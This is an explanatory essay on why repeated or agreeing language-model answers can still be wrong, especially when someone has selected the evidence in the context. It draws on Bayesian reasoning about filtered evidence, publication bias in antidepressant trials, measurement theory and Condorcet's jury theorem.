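# Consistency is not correctness: how selected evidence shapes what a language model concludes

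## What consistency, correctness and selected context mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People use language models to answer questions, summarise files and grade other programs' work. They often check an answer by asking again, and it looks dependable if it comes back the same ten times. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer when a question is repeated or varied. Consistency is separate from correctness, which means that an answer is true or, in a test, that it matches a reference answer the testers have reason to trust.

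One common reason an answer can be consistent but wrong is that whoever chose the material the model answers from left out something that mattered. Suppose a traveller pastes a railway timetable into a chat and asks when the last train leaves. The timetable lists it at 23:40. The railway has since moved the last train to 22:55 and posted a notice on its website, but the traveller did not paste the notice. The model answers 23:40 and will probably give the same answer each time she asks.

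The context is all the text a model receives before it answers. The evidence pool is all the relevant evidence, here the timetable and the notice. A selection rule determines which items from the pool enter the context. The traveller's rule was to paste the page she had saved, and nobody reading the chat afterwards could work that out from the text. A selected context (or curated context) holds only part of the relevant evidence because a person, program or model chose what to include.

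### How a model produces an answer, and from what

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the steps. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

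T is the temperature setting. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

In their example, a customer-support system has four possible next steps. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order has probability 0.64, escalating the case 0.20, asking a clarifying question 0.14 and refusing the request 0.02. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.87, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 0.45. So a decoder that samples from these probabilities at temperature 1 will choose another step in about 36 runs out of 100. Each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one different draw can change everything after it.

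Runs at temperature zero can differ, even though the decoder normally takes the highest-scoring token at each step. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers. This shifts the scores very slightly, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this numerical variation across several models and types of chip, and found that it had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives one answer a high probability will therefore tend to repeat it, whatever made the probability high.

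The context usually holds much more than the user's question. It can include instructions from the company running the service, the earlier conversation, documents, the output of tools such as calculators or databases, and the part of the answer the model has already written. What the model learned in training is stored separately, in its numerical parameters, and the model can answer from either source.

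Documents reach the context by several routes. The user may paste them in, or a search program may select them from a collection and insert them, which is called retrieval. A model may also do the searching, writing the queries itself and perhaps passing only a summary to a second model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, built a small agent (a model that takes actions in a loop) that did its own searching. One tool returned the titles of documents that matched a keyword search, another returned the full text of a chosen document, and a third submitted the final answer. Each question had ten paragraphs. Two contained the necessary facts, and the other eight were distractors. The agent's search terms and choices were therefore part of the selection rule. Over ten runs on the same question, the four models tested averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions.

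Two runs of the same question can therefore rest on different documents. Hydari and Iqbal treat how the context is built as a separate source of variation, because a call with a different context does not repeat the earlier call. With a pasted file, however, every rerun uses exactly the same selection.

### Four kinds of consistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Some of the definitions contradict one another. At least four meanings need separate names, and the traveller could check her answer against each.

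The answer 23:40 passes four checks for consistency, but she still misses the train. If she asks the same question ten times and gets 23:40 each time, the answer has consistency across runs, or repeatability. Asking "When is the final departure?" instead tests consistency across rewordings, and giving the timetable to a second company's model tests consistency across models. She could also ask for an explanation and see whether the conclusion follows from it, which tests coherence within one answer. The model's explanation is coherent because it says that the latest departure in the table is 23:40, so the last train leaves at 23:40.

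Experiments have found each kind of consistency alongside wrong answers. Repeatability is usually measured as the share of runs that give the most common answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run of the experiment. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but no correlation exceeded 0.6.

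In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested how rewording questions affects the answers of several small models. Each model answered 200 questions from a US medical licensing test, with every question put in five styles. The styles ranged from clinical language to everyday wording, and one told the model to answer as a practising physician. The temperature was zero, so the wording was the main thing that could change the answer. A version of Google's Gemma 2 small enough to run on an ordinary computer gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of the 200 questions. It was the most consistent model in the study and the least accurate of those trained to follow instructions.

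Models built by different companies can still have a shared error, the same wrong answer from a common cause, so agreement between them is a weaker check than it looks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The same paper also found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, so the problem need not shrink as models improve.

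Coherence is the kind of consistency most easily mistaken for good reasoning. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models five times on each of sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, all with one verified answer. Every problem also had a version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that left the right answer unchanged. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 0.622 to 0.491. The share of answers whose conclusion followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 0.859 to 0.846, and a score for stability across the five runs fell only from 0.878 to 0.869. Someone who checked only the logic and stability of the answers would hardly have noticed that the models were now getting about half the problems wrong.

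### Correct, and supported by the context

The answer 23:40 is false, but it is what the timetable shows. An answer is supported by the context if the evidence supplied establishes it or makes it probable, whether or not it is true. Researchers also call this attribution, faithfulness or grounding, with small differences in meaning. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs human raters to judge whether an answer accurately represents its source document, and to ignore whether the document itself is correct or trustworthy.

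*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) defines grounding formally. Let E* be everything that follows from the supplied evidence by permitted steps of reasoning. An answer is grounded if every claim in it belongs to E*. This is stricter than the everyday sense of support, because it excludes claims that the evidence only makes likely. The definition does not refer to truth, so in principle one can check grounding without knowing the right answer. The paper proves that grounding and truth are independent by giving a false claim that the evidence implies and a true claim that it does not imply. Its examples are about the boiling point of water and the capital of Australia, and they fill two of the four cells below.

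| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The context supports it** | The documents rank Australia's cities by population. Asked for the two largest, the model answers "Sydney and Melbourne". | A document gives the boiling point of water as 100°C at every altitude. Asked about the summit of Everest, the model answers "100°C". The true figure is near 70°C. |
| **The context does not support it** | The documents on Australian cities do not mention the government. Asked for the capital, the model answers "Canberra" from what it learned in training. | With the same documents and the same question, the model answers "Sydney". |

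A test that counts only right answers groups both cells of the left-hand column together. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that such a test cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right. The difference shows up when memory and context conflict. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that some models kept a confident but mistaken belief despite correct documents, while others accepted fluent but false documents.

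Correctness is also hard to measure. Mehta scored answers by matching their text against a reference. In 52 cases among the hardest questions, a model behaved consistently but was marked wrong. About 30% of these were right answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had "Pasek & Paul", and the rest were real errors. Questions of value or judgement may have no reference answer. For these, *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows tests from economics, where researchers ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price. The tests check whether the answers fit together as theory requires. Passing them shows that a model's answers are coherent, which the paper treats as necessary but not sufficient for trusting its judgement.

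### Reliability, validity and the two parts of an error

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and other social sciences, has older terms for this distinction. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the theory to language models that grade other models' work. It associates reliability with random error, which differs from one repetition to the next, and validity with systematic error.

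Unreliable measurements limit validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. The test's correlation with what it should predict cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63, because random error hides part of any real relationship. So it makes sense to want consistent models, but higher reliability only raises the maximum possible validity and doesn't guarantee a minimum.

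Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, measured consistency and correctness by showing four commercial models eye charts made up of the letter E turned left, right, up or down, and asking for the direction of each letter. On some charts every letter pointed the same way, so a consistent model should give one direction for the whole chart, even if that direction is wrong. In their default mode, the models did so in 96 to 100% of trials. Their overall accuracy ranged from 43 to 97%, and Gemini, the least accurate, would still have passed a check for uniform readings. Claude gave a uniform reading every time, but on the chart where every letter pointed up, it got them all wrong, mostly reading them as down.

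A bathroom scale shows how the two kinds of error add up. Suppose it always reads two kilograms too high and also wobbles a little. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on five times and gets 71.9, 72.1, 72.0, 72.2 and 71.8. The average is 72.0, so the constant part of the error, the bias, is 2. The variance, which is the average squared distance of the readings from their own mean, is 0.02. The average squared error against the true weight is 4.02, which is the bias squared plus the variance:

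error = bias² + variance

The five readings are enough to calculate the variance but not the bias, because a person who weighs 72 kg would get the same five numbers on an unbiased scale. Repeating a measurement reveals only the part of the error that varies. A thousand more readings would give a very precise average, but it would still be 72. Finding the bias requires a known weight or a different scale.

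Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models, generally with at least 30 answers to each question. On a multiple-choice test, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option and variance is the tendency to switch between options. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, so rerunning a model should reveal more of its error on long tasks. The researchers could measure bias only where they had a target answer, so when they removed the answer options from a set of AI safety questions, they could report only how much the replies varied.

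Whether an error counts as bias or variance also depends on what stays the same between runs. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the context from run to run in their multiple-choice tests, so the influence of any particular set counted as variance. If they had used the same set every time, its influence would have counted as bias, and rerunning the model would not have revealed it. The traveller's pasted timetable is also the same on every run, so her answer will be 45 minutes out each time until somebody adds the railway's notice to the context.

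## What can be concluded from evidence that someone has selected

The traveller might have found her mistake by asking why the page she pasted was the only one in the chat. Selected evidence still has some value, and almost nobody has all the evidence. How much it should change a reader's view depends on what it contains and how someone chose it.

### Six positive studies, read five ways

Suppose twenty studies have tested a drug. Each study has a 0.6 chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. Before seeing any results, a reader thinks the drug is as likely to work as not. Six studies came out positive and fourteen negative, and the manufacturer sends the reader only the six positives.

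A positive result is three times as likely if the drug works (0.6 against 0.2). A reader who starts at even odds and takes the six positive studies at face value multiplies her odds by three for each one. She reaches 729 to 1, or a 99.9% probability that the drug works. If she had seen all twenty results, she would also have counted the fourteen negatives, each of which is half as likely if the drug works (0.4 against 0.8). Together they divide the odds by 16,384, which leaves 729 to 16,384, or a probability of about 4%.

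The reader who is 99.9% confident that the drug works commits selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as if it were the whole pool or a random sample of it. She can avoid this without seeing the negative studies if she knows how the manufacturer chose which studies to send. Suppose it sends six positive studies whenever it has at least six. Then she learns from the package only that at least six of the twenty studies were positive. This would happen 99.8% of the time if the drug works and 19.6% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is about 5.1, so she should be 84% confident that the drug works.

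If the manufacturer ran 100 studies under the same policy, a useless drug would produce twenty positives on average and would almost never produce fewer than six. The package would have arrived whether or not the drug worked, so the reader's estimate should stay at about 50%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives all these answers once the selection rule is part of the likelihood. Let H be the hypothesis that the drug works, R the package the reader receives, s the selection rule and E a possible evidence pool. Then:

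P(H | R, s) = P(R | H, s) P(H) / [P(R | H, s) P(H) + P(R | not-H, s) P(not-H)]

P(R | H, s) = Σ_E P(R | E, s) P(E | H)

P(E | H) is the chance that the studies produce results E if H is true. P(R | E, s) is the chance that the manufacturer, given those results, sends this package. The reader who ignores selection uses 0.6⁶ and 0.2⁶ as her likelihoods, which would be right if the manufacturer had picked the six studies before seeing any results.

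| What the manufacturer does | What the reader learns from six positives | Chance that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| Runs 20 studies, picks six before seeing results, sends those | Six out of six were positive | 99.9% |
| Runs 20 studies, sends six positives whenever it has at least six | At least six of 20 were positive | 84% |
| Runs 30 studies, same policy | At least six of 30 were positive | 64% |
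| Runs 100 studies, same policy | At least six of 100 were positive | 50% |
| Runs 20 studies, sends every positive | Exactly six of 20 were positive | 4% |

Every row contains the same six true reports. A language model that received them without being told where they came from would have the same context in all five cases. A deterministic model would therefore give the same answer each time, and no single answer can suit both the top row and the bottom row.

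### Total evidence

Philosophers of probability knew an older form of this problem, which Suppes (1966) illustrates in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* with a man called Jones. Jones has one probability of living another fifteen years given that he is between fifty and sixty, and a different one given that he is between fifty-five and sixty-five. Both descriptions are true of him, so two arguments that seem sound give different probabilities for the same event.

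The usual answer came from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who argued in 1950 that a probability can guide someone's bets only if it takes into account all the relevant evidence they have. He called this the requirement of total evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Carnap placed it in the methodology of induction, the advice on how to apply the logic. Under this requirement, anyone who knows both facts about Jones should use the probability for a man between fifty-five and sixty.

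The reader of the six studies knows that a manufacturer sent her six positive studies and nothing else. That fact is relevant, so the requirement obliges her to take it into account, and the 99.9% figure leaves it out. The requirement does not oblige her to use the fourteen negative studies, because she doesn't have them.

Suppes was suspicious of the requirement for two reasons. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and often could not list it. Deductive logic also has no such rule, so it would be odd if reasoning with probabilities needed one. Suppes preferred to state the condition along with the probability. "The probability is r, given that Jones is between fifty and sixty" and "the probability is s, given that he is between fifty-five and sixty-five" do not contradict each other. The problem arises when someone drops the condition and gives r as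 the probability that Jones will live. A model makes much the same mistake when it goes from "these six studies favour the drug" to "the drug works".

Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) applies the idea to speakers who tell only the truth but choose which truths to tell. A "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not hold a diamond mentions only the true signs that it does. If every true sign must raise the buyer's confidence, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the buyer believe anything.

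According to the essay, the buyer should condition on both the sign and the arguer's choice to mention it. In one of its examples, a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds that the coin favors heads are 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. If they were reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

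The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, door 3 has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses.

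### What a reader can learn from silence

In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's confidence should change while a clever arguer is talking. It starts at 0.5 and rises with each point, then drops sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows there are no more points.

The drug example works this way. Suppose the manufacturer presents its positive studies one at a time and will present all that it has. After the sixth, the reader knows that at least six exist, and her probability is 84%. When no seventh comes, she knows that exactly six exist, and her probability drops to 4%. The drop depends on why the manufacturer stopped. If it had a page limit of six studies, she learns nothing from the absence of a seventh, and her probability stays at 84%.

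In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*, separately analysed sellers who can withhold facts about their goods but cannot lie about them, when both sides know this. The seller with the best goods will reveal their quality, since otherwise buyers would assume they were average. Buyers then know that any silent seller's goods are not the best, so the next-best seller does better by revealing quality too. The same reasoning applies to each seller below, until only those with the worst goods have no reason to speak. Buyers therefore take silence to mean that a seller's goods are among the worst.

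For this to work, buyers must know that the seller has the information and could easily reveal it. A buyer who doesn't know whether the manufacturer ran six studies or a hundred can't tell what is missing. A model reading a pasted file often has the same problem, because the file seldom includes a count of what the sender left out.

### Publication bias in antidepressant trials

Doctors reading medical journals were in a similar position. Studies with positive results are published more often than studies without them, which is called publication bias. Erick Turner and colleagues measured it in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), using the files of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These files held nearly the whole evidence pool, because companies seeking US approval for a drug register their trials with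 the FDA and report the results to it.

The pool held 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as negative. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

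The 11 rewritten trials involved more than selection, because their authors also changed the message of the results. The bias led the journals to overstate the average effect across all the drugs by about a third, but each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data.

A search program that gave a model every published paper would have returned the same 48 successes out of 51, because the selection had happened before the search began. The papers did not include the total number of trials that companies had run.

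### People who know the rule and ignore it

Knowing the selection rule helps only if people think to use it. Enke (2020) tested this in *What You See Is All There Is* with participants who knew the exact rule. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for guessing their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100 and added lower ones only if needed to bring the total shown at this step to three.

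Suppose the first number is 130 and the participant guesses "above". The other five are 110, 130, 150, 70 and 50, and the computer shows only the first three. The four visible numbers average 130. But the participant knows that the two missing numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70. Filling in 70 for each gives an estimate of 110, close to the true average of 106.7.

Participants had to pass a quiz on the rule before starting, and many still averaged only the numbers on the screen. Enke compared them with a control group who had the same information, but with a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. The group with hidden numbers gave answers that leaned towards their first number. Among participants who followed a stable method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely.

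Further versions of the experiment suggest that the missing numbers did not occur to people. People neglected them more when the visible numbers were harder to average, even where the correction was no harder. An on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half. People also neglected the missing numbers when the computer hid them at random, even though they then had no biased selection to correct for and only needed to remember that values were missing. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others.

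### Whether the model or the selector is at fault

People who build and test language models disagree about whether a model that draws a wrong conclusion from a selected context has made an error. One view is that a model faithful to its documents has worked correctly, and the fault lies with whoever left something out. The rating instructions for attribution described earlier reflect this view, since they tell raters to ignore whether the source document is correct. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a study of models that check claims against evidence, also takes this view. Xu gave the models both sides of each question, partly because a one-sided verdict would count as correct if the record had omitted the other side.

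There is a good practical case for this. A company that gives its support system a set of manuals wants answers that follow the manuals, not the model's imperfect recall of its training data. A model that discounted every document would also be useless, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss evidence one dislikes. Even under the manufacturer's policy, the six positives from a pool of twenty should raise the reader's estimate from 50% to 84%.

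But the defence depends on the question. If the user asks whether the six studies reported a benefit, "yes" is true and the context supports it. If the user asks whether the drug works, the six studies make "yes" highly probable only if they are the whole pool or a fair sample of it, and nothing in the context establishes that. A model that answers "the drug works" has assumed it, so the context doesn't fully support the answer, whether or not it is true. The model could keep the condition in its answer, as Suppes did with Jones, and say that the studies favour the drug if no others exist, which is correct whatever the manufacturer withheld.

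How much more we can expect of the model depends on whether it had signs that the evidence was selected. If the traveller's page carried no date, the model had no way to infer that the railway had issued a notice. If the page had "valid until 14 June" printed at the foot and she was travelling in July, the model should have mentioned the date. The six drug studies might also carry signs of selection, such as a covering letter from the manufacturer, or the numbers 2, 5, 9, 11, 16 and 20, which suggest that other studies were left out.

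The results themselves can be a sign that someone selected them. Suppose a reader knows that there were twenty studies and thinks it equally likely that the manufacturer picked six before seeing the results or had a policy of sending six positives whenever it could. Six studies picked in advance would all come out positive less than 5% of the time, even if the drug works. Under the policy, six positives are almost certain if the drug works and quite possible if it doesn't. After seeing six positives, the reader should be about 96% sure that the manufacturer followed the policy. She should put the probability that the drug works at 84%, about the same as if someone had told her the policy.

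A model can often infer that evidence was probably selected even when it cannot determine the selection rule. The selector is to blame for what it left out, and no model can be expected to guess what was not disclosed. But the model is to blame if it ignores signs of selection in the evidence it has, or if it states without qualification a conclusion that holds only when the evidence is complete.

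### Whether models act on the signs they have

Three recent studies tested whether models use signs that some of their evidence is weak, one-sided or repeated. None varied the selection rule, as Enke did with people, so they provide only indirect evidence about selection neglect.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models disregard sources that no careful researcher would trust. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not answer from memory. They prompted the models to ignore any source that was not clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if they lacked reliable information.

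When the only relevant document was untrustworthy, most models used it anyway. OpenAI's o3 repeated a figure from a post in the style of 4chan, an anonymous forum, 99.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with error rates from 37 to 71% depending on the type of source. The models did far better when a trustworthy document contradicted the untrustworthy one. With an encyclopaedia article beside the forum post, o3 was wrong only 1.3% of the time. This matters when evidence is selected, because a one-sided selector leaves out the contradicting document.

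Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that the models could identify the better sources when asked. While writing one summary, Gemini identified a fan-fiction story in its reasoning as creative writing that needed corroboration, but still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that only the story mentioned. The models were from 2025, and those that reasoned before answering generally did better than those that didn't.

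Xu tested newer models on a harder kind of sign, a conflict within the evidence. The models read each claim with its evidence and returned one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or not enough evidence. Xu used 150 claims labelled "conflicting" in AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by human annotators. That label also covers cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but leaves out facts that would change the overall impression.

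One conflicting claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Four newer models, tested one at a time, chose a side on 21 to 48% of the conflicting claims, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" verdict at length, gave three worked examples of it and told them not to reduce such cases to "refuted". When Xu only listed the four verdicts, the rates rose to between 59 and 64%.

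The judges often picked a side even though they could identify the conflict. In a new conversation, Xu gave them the same evidence and asked whether it contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. The check was unreliable for the other two models. When the judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 27 claims, and its list included evidence for the other side on 18 of them.

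Nobody has independently checked AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. The four judges also chose a side between 9 and 29% of the time on claims that the annotators had marked as lacking enough evidence. Those claims are closer than the conflicting ones to the position of a model with a selected context, which also has too little evidence to settle the question.

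*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) measured the gap between noticing a sign and acting on it across thirteen models. In one test, two sources disagreed. Later checks had confirmed seven of eight earlier reports from one source, but only four of eight from the other. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which account it believed. Then they swapped the two records and changed nothing else. A sensible reader going only by the records would switch sides, since a source that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than chance.

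| Model | Correctly named the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the better source, but two made little or no use of that information in their answers. Qwen3.8-27B's answers would look very stable in a test that varied the sources' records. GPT-6 Sol's answers changed every time, so the gap between identifying the better source and using that information is not a fixed property of language models.

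Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models distinguish repeated evidence from new evidence. Repeating a report shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report shifted them by 5.7. When the second speaker reported a separate observation, the shift was 58.7 points. For GPT-5.4, which had responded so little to a source's record, a separate observation produced a shift of 75 points. A model can therefore respond strongly to one cue and barely to another. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42.3 points in this test but by only 0.7 when the evidence was arranged differently.

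Prompts can change this, much as Enke's reminder did for people. Swapping the records shifted Qwen3.5-27B by only 1 point. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the question, the shift grew to 25.6 points. Setting the facts out as a ledger made no difference, but adding a general principle for weighing evidence raised the shift to 64.4 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never shifted by more than 0.6 points on the same test, although the principle did make it more sensitive to whether reports came from separate observations.

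## When agreement among answers is evidence that they are right

When someone reruns a model and gets ten matching answers, those answers may be ten separate observations or one observation repeated ten times. Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction. The mathematics for working out how strongly agreement supports an answer began with the study of juries.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In a 1785 essay on the probability of majority decisions, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet presented his jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing the right answer, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches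 certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101. If p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero as the group grows.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to get reliable answers from unreliable problem-solvers, states the theorem as a bound. If an odd number n of voters are each right with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). Voters who are only slightly better than chance therefore need to be in large groups. At p = 0.55, the bound falls to one in a thousand with about 1,400 voters.

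When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. The right answer will win nearly every large vote if the model's errors scatter over dozens of wrong answers, but it will lose nearly every one if the errors all fall on the same wrong answer.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues applied voting to language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They had a model work through each problem in writing forty times, with random sampling, and kept the most common final answer. On grade-school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, from 57% to 74%. Many of the model's errors were slips that differed from run to run, and voting removes errors of that kind. Like averaging the readings of the bathroom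 scale, voting reduces the variance but not the bias.

### Voters with a common cause

Reruns of a model are not independent voters. They share the model's parameters, the prompt and usually the whole context. Aksu represents everything the voters have in common by a variable S, and writes p(S) for the probability that each voter is right once S is fixed. Given S, the voters err independently, so in a large group the share of right votes settles close to p(S). The majority is then right whenever p(S) is above one half and wrong whenever it is below. As long as p(S) is never exactly one half, this means that as the number of voters grows:

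P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which the common cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters cannot reduce that share.

A hypothetical model answers questions that each have two possible answers, using context somebody else selected. In 80% of cases the context is sound, and each run is right with probability 0.9. In the other 20% it is misleading, and each run is right with probability 0.2. Overall, a run is right 76% of the time.

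Five runs now give the same answer. The chance of five right answers is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵, or 0.472. The chance of five wrong ones is 0.8 × 0.1⁵ + 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or 0.066. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 88% of the time. Someone who knew only the average accuracy of 0.76 and assumed that the runs were independent would calculate 0.76⁵ / (0.76⁵ + 0.24⁵), or 99.7%. They would expect about one unanimous answer in 320 to be wrong, but the shared context raises that to about one in eight. It also raises the share of cases with a unanimous answer from 25% to 54%.

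Majority votes show the same gap:

| Number of runs | Majority wrong if runs were independent | Majority wrong with the shared context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 19.5% |
| 9 | 4.2% | 19.7% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 20% |

With the shared context, the majority vote works best at five runs and gets slightly worse as more are added. A small group of runs given a misleading context will sometimes reach a correct majority by luck, but a large group almost never will.

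In this example, a longer unanimous streak is some evidence that the answer is right. When twenty runs agree, the answer is right 98% of the time, although twenty runs agree in only about 10% of cases. Longer streaks help here because the misleading context is less persuasive than the sound one. It leads to the answer it supports in 80% of runs, compared with 90% for the sound context. If both rates were 90%, a unanimous answer would be right 80% of the time, however many runs agreed. If the misleading context's rate were 95%, longer streaks would be less reliable, and a unanimous answer would be right 75% of the time with five runs but only 58% with twenty. The misleading context could easily be the more persuasive one, because a file may be easier to read once someone has removed the awkward documents.

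A second formula expresses the loss as a number of voters. Let r be the correlation between two voters' being right, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of voters is

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent voters approaches 1/r. Aksu notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. In the example above, r is 0.43, so five runs are equivalent to 1.8 independent runs, and adding more runs cannot raise that above 2.3.

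The formula measures how tightly the share of right votes clusters, but not where. If each run on a misleading context were right with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, the runs would still be correlated, but each would be more likely right than wrong on either kind of context. A majority vote over many runs would then almost always be right.

### Newspapers and witnesses

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. He argues that the picture cannot confirm the memory unless the picture itself can be tested for correctness. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed is true. A second copy would help only by revealing a smudge or a torn page in the first.

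In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described several witnesses, none of them very reliable, who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, because the reports would be unlikely to match if the story were false.

Agreement between two witnesses is strong evidence when there are many possible answers and the witnesses are independent and do better than guessing. For example, suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness independently names the culprit with probability 0.3 and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If both name the same person, that person is the culprit with probability 95%. With only four suspects, the witnesses match by accident more often, and the probability drops to 36%. If the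 second witness merely repeats the first, it stays at 30% however many suspects there are. If both witnesses are guessing, their agreement adds nothing, so the probability is 1% for 100 suspects.

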